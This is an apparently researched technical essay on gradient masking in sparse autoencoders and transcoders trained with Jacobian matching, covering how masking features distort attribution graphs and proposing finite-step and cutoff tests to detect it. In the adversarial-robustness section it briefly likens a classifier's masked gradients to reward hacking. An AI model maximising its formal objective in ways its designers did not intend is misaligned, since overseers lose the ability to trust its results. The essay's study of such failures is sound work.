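Gradient masking can occur only if the loss falls when a feature contributes more gradient and the sparsity penalty depends on how active the feature is. Jacobian matching with an L1 penalty meets these conditions in both SAEs and transcoders. Under TopK, only k features can be active at once, so masking can correct only a small part of a Jacobian like the identity.

Gradient SAEs do not meet the first condition, because a feature cannot raise its rank by increasing its own contribution to the SAE's Jacobian. Jacobian SAEs do not meet it either. Farnik and colleagues would like to extend their method beyond TopK, and if an L1 penalty replaced TopK, barely active features would incur little penalty. But a large gradient would still raise the loss, so replacing TopK would not by itself encourage masking.

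## Effects on attribution and circuit tracing

Attribution methods estimate how much each input or component of a network contributed to an output. Most use gradients, and some also multiply the gradients by activations. A masking feature has its full effect on a plain gradient, but almost no effect once a method multiplies by the feature's small activation. The two kinds of method can therefore give different explanations of the same output, even with the same transcoder.

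### From gradients to attribution graphs

The simplest attribution is the gradient of one output, a row of the Jacobian, which covers only very small changes to the inputs.

Activation patching tests a larger change directly. Researchers run the model on one text, replace the activation of one component with its value from a contrasting text, and measure how the output changes. Every component needs a separate run, which becomes slow with thousands of components. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from a single backward pass:

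effect ≈ ∇ₐm · (a′ − a).

Here m is some measure of the output, a is the component's activation and a′ is its value on the contrasting text.

Marks, Rager and colleagues applied this to SAE features in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). In one example, they contrast "The teacher" with "The teachers", and m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If there is no contrasting text, they set a′ to zero, so a feature's score is the negative of its activation times the gradient. They keep the features whose scores exceed a threshold, then select the connections between them in a similar way. On subject-verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

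Attribution graphs extend the idea to transcoders. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, the nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the reconstruction errors and the possible next tokens. As in the method of Dunefsky and colleagues, the edge from a source s to a target t is the source's activation times a fixed weight,

A(s → t) = aₛ w(s → t),

where w includes paths through attention layers with frozen attention patterns. A feature's incoming edges add up to the sum inside its activation function, apart from any bias.

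To find out which nodes matter for the output, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If A now stands for the matrix of rescaled edges, the matrix

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the total influence of each node on every other node along paths of any length. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and all but about one in 500 edges.

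Ameisen and colleagues describe these thresholds as arbitrary choices that balance detail against readability. For one prompt about an acronym, they published graphs at several node thresholds. The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
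| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, find the earlier features that contribute most to it, discard the rest, and repeat the process for each feature they keep. Their method therefore never traces the inputs of a feature whose contribution is small.

### The masked example as a graph

In the three-coordinate example, the first output of the original layer, y₁, depends only on x₁. At p = (1, 1, 1), two features of the masked transcoder contribute to y₁. The datapoint feature produces it, and one masking feature subtracts a little from it. With the three inputs as source nodes with activation 1 and ε = 0.01, the edges are as follows.

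| Feature | Edge from x₁ | Edge from x₂ | Edge from x₃ | Bias | Activation | Edge to y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datapoint | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Masking | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The masking feature has two incoming edges as large as those of the datapoint feature. They add up to 2, and the bias cancels all but 0.01 of that. The earlier feature with s = 100 has larger weights, so its incoming edges add up to 100, but its activation is still only 0.01. A researcher who saw only the incoming edges might think that the inputs strongly activate this feature.

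The plain gradient of y₁ is the first row of the masked Jacobian. The datapoint feature contributes (1, 1, 1) to this row, and the masking feature contributes (0, −1, −1), which cancels the last two entries. The result, (1, 0, 0), attributes y₁ to x₁ alone, as in the original layer.

The attribution graph gives a different answer. The masking feature supplies 0.01 of the 1.01 that reaches y₁ in absolute terms, or about 1%. The graph divides that 1% equally between x₂ and x₃, and divides the other 99% equally among all three inputs. The influence of each node on y₁ is then

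| Node | Influence on y₁ |
|---|---|
| Datapoint feature | 0.990 |
| x₂ | 0.335 |
| x₃ | 0.335 |
| x₁ | 0.330 |
| Masking feature | 0.010 |

The masking feature ranks last, so pruning removes it before any other node. The pruned graph attributes y₁ to the datapoint feature and attributes that feature equally to x₁, x₂ and x₃.

Skipping the pruning would not help. Because the method takes absolute values, the negative edge from the masking feature adds to the influence of x₂ and x₃ instead of cancelling it. The only input that matters in the original layer therefore ranks slightly below x₂ and x₃.

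Pruning could remove many masking features at once. In the earlier SAE example, 2,254 barely active features completed the Jacobian while together adding less than 1% to L1. An 80% threshold could easily discard such features.

### Two kinds of error

A replacement layer can score well on a gradient measure even when the features that researchers read are not faithful. Adding the masking features raises the Jacobian agreement at p from 0.58 to exactly 1 but leaves the datapoint feature unchanged. A researcher who used Jacobian agreement to decide whether to trust the graph would therefore become more confident in an explanation that hadn't improved.

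Second, methods that weight features by activation can disagree with methods that don't. To see which are right, we can lower one input at a time from 1 to 0.9 and record the change in y₁.

| Change in y₁ | x₁ lowered | x₂ lowered | x₃ lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from the transcoder's Jacobian | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from the pruned graph | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
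| Masked transcoder | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The Jacobian correctly predicts how the original layer behaves but not how the transcoder does, because the masking feature switches off once x₂ or x₃ has fallen by 0.01. The pruned graph describes the transcoder well but the original layer badly, because the two use different mechanisms. Comparing their Jacobians does not reveal this difference, since the Jacobians match.

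Attribution patching can produce both answers in the same analysis, depending on what we score. If we score the transcoder's own features, attribution patching multiplies each gradient by an activation, and the masking feature gets 1% of the credit. If we score something earlier in the network, the gradient passes back through the masking feature at full strength and cancels the credit due to x₂ and x₃. The datapoint feature then appears to cause y₁, and x₂ appears to have no effect on y₁, even though the datapoint feature depends on x₂.

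Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path, avoid most of this problem. On the straight line from zero to p, the masking feature is active only in the last 0.5%, so the credit for y₁ is (0.333, 0.328, 0.328), which reveals the memorisation. Marks and colleagues had a different reason for choosing integrated gradients over attribution patching in their experiments. Attribution patching underestimated the true effects in the first MLP layer and the early layers of the residual stream, the running sum that passes from layer to layer.

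Some gradient-based methods are not at risk. Ameisen and colleagues block gradients at the MLP outputs when they compute an edge, so the edge depends only on the two features it connects and the frozen attention layers between them, and a masking feature elsewhere cannot change it. If researchers use a dictionary only to name directions and compute the gradients in the original model, the dictionary's Jacobian is not part of the calculation.

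### How fragile attributions are in practice

No study has measured how masking features affect attributions in a language model. The studies below measure how well gradient attributions predict real effects in general, which indicates how much error researchers should expect even without masking.

Li tested attribution graphs between pairs of SAEs at adjacent layers of a Pythia model. At each of 512 positions in text, Li set each active feature of the earlier SAE to zero in turn and compared the predicted changes in the later SAE's activations with the actual changes. The error is the size of the difference divided by the size of the actual change, so predicting no change would give an error of 1.

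On five public pairs of TopK SAEs, the median error was between 0.74 and 0.80. The main cause was that the graph holds the set of active features fixed. In 74% to 89% of cases, removing one feature changed which features were active in the next SAE. In those cases, the features that became active or inactive accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change, on average. When Li added the predicted changes to every feature's score and selected the top k again, the median error fell to between 0.03 and 0.13.

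A pair of ReLU SAEs did much better, with a median error of 0.075 even without this correction. Removing a feature still switched some other feature on or off in 69% of cases, but a ReLU feature's activation does not jump when it switches, and the features that switched accounted for only 5% of the squared change.

Masking features could make ReLU graphs much less accurate. In the three-coordinate example, the graph predicts that lowering x₂ from 1 to 0.9 will reduce the activations of two masking features by 0.1 each, but they start at 0.01, so they can fall by only 0.01. With decoders scaled to length 1, as in Li's study, the relative error is 0.73. Applying the ReLU to the predicted scores removes the error. Li's ReLU pair had a median error of 0.003 when one feature was scaled to 0.9 of its activation. This shows no sign of widespread masking, but there was little reason to expect any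 in ordinary SAEs. A median over varied text would also miss a problem confined to one repeated point.

The corrected graph predicted features better than the ordinary graph but predicted the model's output worse. Li wrote the predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and measured its preference for the correct verb form over 4,893 interventions. The average error was 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.285 for the corrected one, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change. The test held the SAE's reconstruction error fixed, but in the real model this error changes and partly cancels the effect of features that become active or inactive. As in the masked example, a graph can describe the dictionary accurately without describing the model well.

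Attribution patching also makes errors without a sparse dictionary. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared it with activation patching on attention heads and neurons in models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure was the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. This error varied from 7% for Gemma 2 2B on a number-comparison task to 69% for Pythia-410M on factual recall. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated one attention head's effect by a factor of 4.4, ranking it 27th instead of 7th.

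They traced most of the error to nonlinearities in the layers after the patched component, and proposed adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. In the best case, this cut the error from 7.4% to 0.6%. On one task with Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47% because the patches were too large for the approximation. Splitting the correction into five steps brought the error down to 18%.

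The single-step correction would not detect a masking feature in a ReLU transcoder, because a ReLU is piecewise linear and its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the switching point. In the example, the corrected prediction for lowering x₂ by 0.1 is still zero. With five steps of 0.02, the masking feature has turned off by the start of the second step, and the prediction becomes −0.08, close to the transcoder's actual change of −0.09. Zhang and Wang leave the size of the error from SAE encoders to future work.

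*AtP* (2024) describes a failure that looks more like masking. It found components with substantial positive and negative effects that cancelled in the gradient, so attribution patching wrongly scored them as unimportant. It proposes randomly dropping parts of the gradient during the backward pass to break up the cancellation. In the masked example, dropping the path through the masking feature would restore a gradient of 1 for x₂. In that case, though, the cancelled gradient is correct for the original layer, and the restored one shows what the transcoder is doing.

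Researchers often use activation patching to check the components with the largest estimated effects. This would miss x₂ and x₃ in the masked example, because their estimated effects are zero. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, give a reason to check a wider range of components. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and each component's error tended to be similar across prompts. On a single prompt, the errors of many components had the same sign.

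The method therefore tests a sample that includes components with small estimates, and uses the median error in the sample to correct the estimates for untested components. In the same running time, this lowered the average error in Gemma 2 9B by 17% to 26% compared with checking only the largest estimates. When there were enough earlier prompts to learn each component's typical error, corrections reduced the error of average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%. A masking feature at a repeated point would cause the same error each time, so an exact test there could expose it, but a correction shared across all components would not fix the error.

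The choice of output measure can also make gradients misleading. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the input to all of a classifier's logits (its raw scores for each answer) can give each logit almost any gradient without changing the classifier's probabilities. The added function cancels in the difference between two log-probabilities, the kind of measure Marks and colleagues use. Taking this difference would not remove the effect of a masking feature, because that feature changes what the layer passes to the rest of the model.

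### What interventions can catch

Defenders of these methods can reply that researchers can test gradient-based predictions by intervening on the original model, and that the predicted effects often occur.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested gradient attributions of SAE features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Their tasks included factual recall, arithmetic and completing patterns. When they steered the model slightly along a feature's decoder, the median ratio of the actual effect to the effect predicted by the gradient was between 1.000 and 1.001. When they removed single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases where removal had an effect. A linear probe, which predicts the effect from how the feature and the output vary together across prompts, got the direction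 right in only 17% to 35%.

The gradients became less reliable for larger changes. When steering was as strong as a feature's maximum activation, they still had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that strength, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted value.

These results support using gradients taken in the original model. Guo and colleagues compute how the output responds to changes in the model's activations, and the SAE only determines which direction to change them in and by how much. Masking features in the SAE could not alter those gradients, so the study doesn't test whether a gradient taken through a dictionary is reliable.

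Ameisen and colleagues also tested their attribution graphs by intervening on the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59, the graph shows one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, altering only the last digit, as the graph suggested. For 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph, one at a time. A feature's influence on a later feature in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing it.

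A masking feature would fit this correlation well, because it has little influence in the graph and removing it has little effect. The datapoint feature would also pass a simple test. It accounts for the layer's whole output at p, so subtracting its contribution from the original layer's output would greatly change later layers, even though the original layer has no such feature.

The test that catches the error is to remove a feature before the layer. Suppose this earlier feature writes x₂ and a later feature reads y₁. According to the graph, removing the earlier feature weakens the datapoint feature, which in turn weakens the later one. In the original model, the datapoint feature is certain to weaken, because its activation is computed from the layer's input. But the later feature doesn't change, because the original layer computes y₁ from x₁ alone.

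Ameisen and colleagues make the same distinction. They note that with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost guaranteed to match the graph, so the real test is whether the predicted effects further downstream occur. The results they show from this test include few pairs of features with a large predicted influence and no actual effect, the pattern an unfaithful datapoint feature would produce. But the test used only 20 prompts, which are unlikely to include many of the repeated points where masking adds least to the loss.

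The interventions on individual mechanisms are also coarser than the attribution graphs. The researchers usually change several related features at once and check only the direction of the effect. They choose the layer where the intervention has the largest effect, and often push features to negative multiples of their original activations because setting them to zero changes the output too little. Such an intervention can confirm that a group of features matters without showing which inputs the original layer uses.

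Checks inside the graph cannot replace tests on the original model. In the masked example, each feature's incoming edges and bias sum exactly to its activation, so the graph passes any test of whether the contributions add up. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for the image generator FLUX.1, uses such a consistency check but notes that a graph can pass it and still mispredict the original model. It therefore also removes features from the original model and compares the effects with the graph's predictions, using the top 30 features for each target.

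Removing features one at a time reveals little about those with no measurable effect. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), most features of transcoders that write to several layers had zero effect when removed individually, because other features compensated. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in Gemma 2 2B, and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B. This test could not distinguish a masking feature from these redundant features, even if the masking feature supplied much of the Jacobian.

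## Testing whether a Jacobian match is real

A transcoder can match a layer's Jacobian at a training point and still behave differently from the layer a short distance away. Researchers who study attacks on classifiers encountered a related problem years earlier, and some of their tests also apply to transcoders.

### Gradient masking in adversarial robustness

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. Attackers usually find the change by computing the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the input, then moving the input in the direction that raises the error. A defence can therefore seem to work only because the gradient no longer points towards harmful changes, even though such changes still exist.

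Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, called this gradient masking. They got around it by training a substitute classifier to imitate the target's answers and using the substitute's gradients. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to resist input changes of size 0.15 and attacked it with changes of size 0.3. Attacks based on its own gradient succeeded in 10% of cases, and attacks based on the substitute's gradient succeeded in 39%. When training used changes of size 0.3, both rates were about 1%. They concluded that making a model resist only very small changes is a form of gradient masking, while making it resist larger ones can stop the attack.

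The closest precedent for the transcoder trick is in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* by Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017). They studied an image classifier trained on adversarial examples, each made by taking a single step along the classifier's own gradient. The training loss could fall either because the classifier became resistant to harmful changes, or because its gradient became so misleading that a single step produced harmless changes. The second happened. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which an AI system maximises its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

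The classifier's gradients had an average size of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for an ordinary classifier, so they had not vanished, but they pointed in directions that were unhelpful for an attack. Tramèr and colleagues got around this by moving each image a small random distance before computing the gradient. This raised the classifier's error rate under attack from 27% to 65%, while the ordinary classifier's rose only from 70% to 80%.

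In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguish masking that a model learns from masking built into a defence, for instance through a step with no derivative. They call the built-in kind "obfuscated gradients". Seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on it, and they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

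Masking can also arise by accident. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) studies a training method that protects personal data by limiting the size of each training gradient and adding noise. When the limit was high and there was a lot of noise, gradient-based attacks on one of the two architectures stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached full success. Attacks on the other architecture did not plateau in this way.

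Like Jacobian agreement, CLEVER is a score computed from gradients. It estimates how large a change to the input is needed to fool a classifier. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that this estimate can be too high, for example when the classifier contains a staircase function, which rises but is flat almost everywhere.

### Which warning signs carry over

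Gradient masking in transcoders only partly resembles gradient masking in classifiers. A classifier's masked gradient is a bad guide to harmful input changes, so an attacker has trouble finding the classifier's weaknesses. Transcoder masking involves no attacker. The transcoder's gradient at the training point describes the original layer correctly, as the loss requires, and is misleading only about the transcoder itself.

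Researchers testing a transcoder can run the original layer on any input to see what the output should be. This gives them an advantage over researchers testing a classifier, who cannot easily tell whether an attack failed because the classifier is robust or because the attack was poor.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients and caution that the list may not cover every case. The right-hand column of the table gives the nearest equivalents for a transcoder, which are extrapolations and not published tests.

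| Warning sign in a classifier | Equivalent in a transcoder |
|---|---|
| A single gradient step works better than many small ones | The predicted change in the output shifts sharply when we recompute the Jacobian along the way |
| Attacks that ignore the gradient work better than attacks that use it | The output changes by a different amount than the Jacobian predicts |
| Random search finds harmful changes that gradient attacks miss | Random nearby inputs give large errors although the Jacobians match |
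| Attacks of unlimited size sometimes fail | None |
| Allowing larger changes does not make attacks more successful | None |

The last two signs depend on the fact that a large enough change can fool any classifier. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that an unlimited attack can turn every image the same shade of grey, which leaves nothing to classify. A transcoder has no such fixed endpoint, and even a good one may be wrong far from its training data.

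Nobody appears to have tried the tests below on a transcoder trained with Jacobian matching. The tests follow from the formulas for ReLU features. The numbers come from the hand-built example in which three masking features correct the Jacobian of a memorising transcoder at p = (1, 1, 1).

### Finite steps

The most direct test is to move the input a finite distance and compare how much the two outputs change. The table shows this comparison for x₁, where each masking feature has an activation of ε = 0.01 at p.

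| Change in x₁ | Change in the layer's output | Change in the transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| −0.005 | (−0.005, 0, 0) | (−0.005, 0, 0) |
| −0.02 | (−0.02, 0, 0) | (−0.02, −0.01, −0.01) |
| −0.1 | (−0.1, 0, 0) | (−0.1, −0.09, −0.09) |
| +0.1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0) |

Lowering x₁ by 0.1 switches off the two masking features that read it. The transcoder's second and third outputs are then 0.9 instead of 1. Raising x₁ by the same amount makes these features more active, so they keep correcting the gradient and no new error appears. A test that moved the input in only one direction could miss the problem.

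The step also has to be long enough to switch the masking features off. But even a good transcoder matches the original layer less closely over long steps, so it makes sense to try a range of step lengths. If masking explains the match, the error should be close to zero for the shortest steps and then rise abruptly once the masking features switch off.

Random directions are a poor choice in a large model. In n dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically moves the input only about 1/√n along any given encoder, which is about 1/50 for the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B. A feature that switches off after the input moves 0.01 against its encoder would therefore usually stay on for random steps shorter than about 0.5. Stepping directly against the encoders of suspicious features is far more sensitive, but we first need to know which ones they are.

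### Agreement at nearby inputs

We can also recompute Jacobian agreement at slightly perturbed inputs, much as Tramèr and colleagues took a random step before computing the gradient. Suppose we add Gaussian noise to the three coordinates of p, with a spread much larger than ε but too small to switch on the transcoder's ordinary features. Each masking feature reads two coordinates and stays on if their combined shift is greater than −ε.

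The number of masking features that stay on is then 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the agreement is 0.58, 0.65, 0.77 or 1 respectively. The average is 0.75, compared with 1 at p and 0.58 without masking. Adding noise therefore detects the masking but underestimates it, because upward shifts leave the masking features on. If we only lower the coordinates, by more than ε, all three features switch off and agreement falls to 0.58. Lowering them is also the right test for the toy data, because none of their coordinates exceeds 1.

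Testing on held-out data instead of adding noise can miss the clearest case of masking. A masking feature for a special token that opens every text would work just as well on held-out texts, because the activations at that token are identical. Only an artificial disturbance, such as noise, would expose it.

Adding the test disturbances to the training data could improve the transcoder, but it would weaken the test. In a similar case, Tramèr and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on attacks that began with a random step. It classified more than 90% of such examples correctly, but only 18% of those from a stronger attack that took 20 steps. Training should therefore leave out at least one kind of disturbance used in the test.

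### Leaving out weakly active features

The tests so far show that a match is fragile but not which features are responsible. To find out, we can recompute the Jacobian using only features whose contribution to the output exceeds a cutoff τ:

J_τ(x) = Σ dᵢ wᵢᵀ, summed over features with aᵢ‖dᵢ‖ > τ.

In the example, a cutoff of 0.05 removes the three masking features. Jacobian agreement falls from 1 to 0.58, and each of the three outputs moves from 0.99 to the correct value of 1. So these features greatly improve the agreement but make the output slightly worse, as we would expect of features that exist only to satisfy the Jacobian term.

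Results from a real transcoder would be harder to interpret because the L1 penalty leaves some ordinary features barely active, and these contribute legitimately to the Jacobian. A second transcoder, trained in the same way but without the Jacobian term, is a useful control. Suppose Jacobian agreement is 0.3 in the control and 0.5 with Jacobian matching. If the whole gain disappears when we leave out features that supply 1% of the output, it probably comes from masking.

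A Jacobian's rank limits how high its agreement can be, which gives us a stricter version of this test. We can compute the maximum agreement possible with only the features above the cutoff. If the measured agreement is higher, the weak features must contribute to it. In the example, only the datapoint feature is above the cutoff, so the maximum is √(1/3), or 0.58, and an agreement of 1 is impossible without the weak features. This version needs no control transcoder, but it still can't distinguish masking features from ordinary weak ones.

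To pick out individual features, we can divide the size of a feature's contribution to the Jacobian by the size of its contribution to the output:

‖wᵢ‖‖dᵢ‖ / (aᵢ‖dᵢ‖) = ‖wᵢ‖ / aᵢ.

For a ReLU feature, this is one divided by the distance at which the feature switches off. In the example, it is far higher for the masking features than for the datapoint feature.

The median ratio over all the inputs that activate a feature is more informative than the ratio on a single input, because an ordinary feature can also be barely active on one input. The lowest ratio would be less reliable than the median, since a masking feature can be strongly active on a few unusual inputs.

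A JumpReLU feature switches off when its activation a falls to its threshold θ, so its distance from switching off is (a − θ)/‖w‖, not a/‖w‖. A feature just above its threshold can have an ordinary a/‖w‖ and still be about to switch off.

Passing all these tests would show that the transcoder behaves like the layer near the tested inputs, but not that it has the same features. In the toy example, many different sets of features give the correct Jacobian. Only a comparison with the layer's real units can show which set is right, and in most language models nobody knows what those units are.

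Korznikov and colleagues' small language model would allow such a comparison. Exactly eight neurons are active in each of its MLP layers, so a transcoder with eight active features could match the Jacobian perfectly without weak features. The model's vectors have only 256 numbers, so the full Jacobian has 65,536 entries, which is small enough to compute exactly. Researchers could train two transcoders with Jacobian matching, one with an L1 penalty and one with a penalty closer to L0, and look for weak features that match no real neuron. However, the model's own neurons jump on and off as they enter and leave the top eight, so even a perfect copy would respond abruptly to some finite steps.

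### Measurements in language models

Nobody appears to have published a language-model transcoder trained with Jacobian matching. The available measurements come from transcoders trained only for accuracy and sparsity. They indicate how large a gap Jacobian matching would have to close, but not how often masking occurs.

Lindsey and colleagues compared transcoders with an alternative design, the sparse mixture of linear transforms. It computes

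Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) Uₜ Vₜ x,

where φ is an activation function such as the ReLU. Each unit t has a gate, φ(eₜ · x − bₜ), that works like the activation of a transcoder feature. But where a feature adds a fixed decoder vector to the output, the unit applies a matrix, UₜVₜ, to the input. To save parameters, the matrices have limited ranks, from 32 to 512 in the best-performing version. The sparsity penalty multiplies each gate's value by the size of its matrix.

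These mixtures had higher Jacobian agreement than transcoders at the same L0, and their agreement was more stable as they grew. Lindsey and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. The comparison somewhat favors the mixtures, because L0 counts a unit that applies a rank-512 matrix the same as a feature that adds a single vector.

Agreement falls as transcoders grow, but rank does not explain this because the rank limit depends on L0, not dictionary size. One possible reason is that larger transcoders split a computation into more specific cases. Lindsey and colleagues describe transcoder features for single arithmetic facts, such as 6 + 9 ending in 5, where the model itself may use a more general method. They did not test whether such features cause the decline.

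Mixtures of linear transforms are not immune to masking. With a ReLU gate of value aₜ > 0, a unit contributes

aₜ UₜVₜ + (UₜVₜ x) eₜᵀ

to the Jacobian. The first term can have a high rank, but it shrinks as the gate closes. The second is a single outer product, and its size does not depend on aₜ. A barely active unit with a long vector eₜ could therefore supply a large gradient at almost no cost under L1, just as a transcoder feature can. But it could not use the high rank of its matrix to do so, and masking a gradient in many directions would still take many units.

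Shabalin and Piotrowski asked which features account for the agreement that transcoders do have. Each neuron in Gemma 3 4B multiplies two functions of the input x, σ(g · x) and u · x, where σ is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. When the neuron is strongly active, it responds mainly to the direction u + g or u − g, depending on the sign of its activation. For this analysis, they called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with one of these directions and its decoder had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the same neuron's output weights.

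They then summed the outer products for each group of features and compared each sum with the layer's true Jacobian. They found that nearly all of the agreement of about 0.3 comes from features that copy a neuron. The other features may still describe real concepts, but their gradients barely resemble the layer's.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also computed the Jacobian from only the most active neurons of the original layer, using as many neurons as the transcoder had active features. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models they tested, this method scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders and came fairly close to the maximum the rank allows. Jacobian matching could therefore raise agreement only by a limited amount without more active features. Under an L1 penalty, barely active features would raise it further with the least added penalty, so very high agreement in such a model should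 arouse suspicion.

Two details of the procedure matter when looking for masking. Shabalin and Piotrowski discard the first three positions of each text, which removes the most obvious repeated point. They also correct for the normalisation step after each MLP layer, because without the correction fewer than ten neurons or features dominate the cosine similarity in many layers. A few large contributions can therefore determine the score, with or without masking.

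Their experiments also suggest two ways to raise Jacobian agreement without a gradient term. The first is to start each encoder close to a neuron's input direction. With this start, 92% of encoders ended up with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% under ordinary training. The second is to add a loss that pulls each feature's weights towards a combination of up to four neurons. This gave higher Jacobian agreement than ordinary training but a somewhat larger output error. Neither method rewards a feature for the size of its gradient, so neither directly encourages masking features.

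Shabalin and Piotrowski measured only first-order faithfulness, comparing Jacobians but not responses to finite changes. An agreement of 0.3 is low enough that masking is not the main worry. Finite-step tests would matter much more if Jacobian matching raised agreement close to the ceiling.

### Steps that cross-layer transcoders skip

Some errors arise between layers. The features of a cross-layer transcoder can write to later layers as well as their own. In the toy model of Boolean logic mentioned earlier, a transcoder of this kind skipped a step of the computation.

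The toy model has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. It determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1),

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

and the second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The trained transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers on all 16 possible inputs, but it used eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Its features computed i directly from a, b, c and d, and bypassed the intermediate values on which the real model relies.

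The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it usually depends on the Euclidean norm of a feature's decoders joined into one vector. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers therefore adds only twice the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, whereas four separate features, each writing to one layer, would add four times as much.

There is some evidence of the same problem in language models. The researchers who built the toy model also trained transcoders on GPT-2. With cross-layer transcoders, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while transcoders that write to one layer showed no such pattern. In Gemma 2 2B, the two kinds led to different explanations of how the model completes a well-known software licence. Cross-layer transcoders suggested pure memorisation, while single-layer transcoders suggested general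 grammar plus some memorisation. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so this case doesn't show which explanation is wrong.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in two public cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the model and layer. They treat this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful.

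Whether a gradient test catches a skipped step depends on which gradient it uses. Consider the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and a hand-built first-layer feature, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), that writes directly to i. This feature and the original model both give i = 1, and both give (1, −1, 1, −1) as the gradient of i with respect to the four inputs. Small finite changes to the inputs also give identical results. A test that uses only the model's inputs and final output would therefore miss the skipped step.

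Testing the second layer alone would catch it. In the original model, i rises at a rate of 1 with each of e, f, g and h. If we hold the first-layer features fixed, the transcoder's version of i does not change with these values, because the transcoder has no active features in the second layer.

But if training included a Jacobian term for that layer, masking could hide the skipped step again. Suppose we add a second-layer feature, ReLU(e + f + g + h − 2 + ε), that writes to i. Whenever both pairs differ, e + f + g + h = 2, so the feature's activation is only ε, but it supplies all the missing derivatives. It is off on every other input. The first-layer features still produce almost all of i, and the second layer now passes the Jacobian test.

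A finite change to the intermediate values would expose the shortcut with or without masking. If we set e to zero at the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and leave a, b, c and d unchanged, i falls from 1 to 0 in the original model but only by ε in the masked transcoder.
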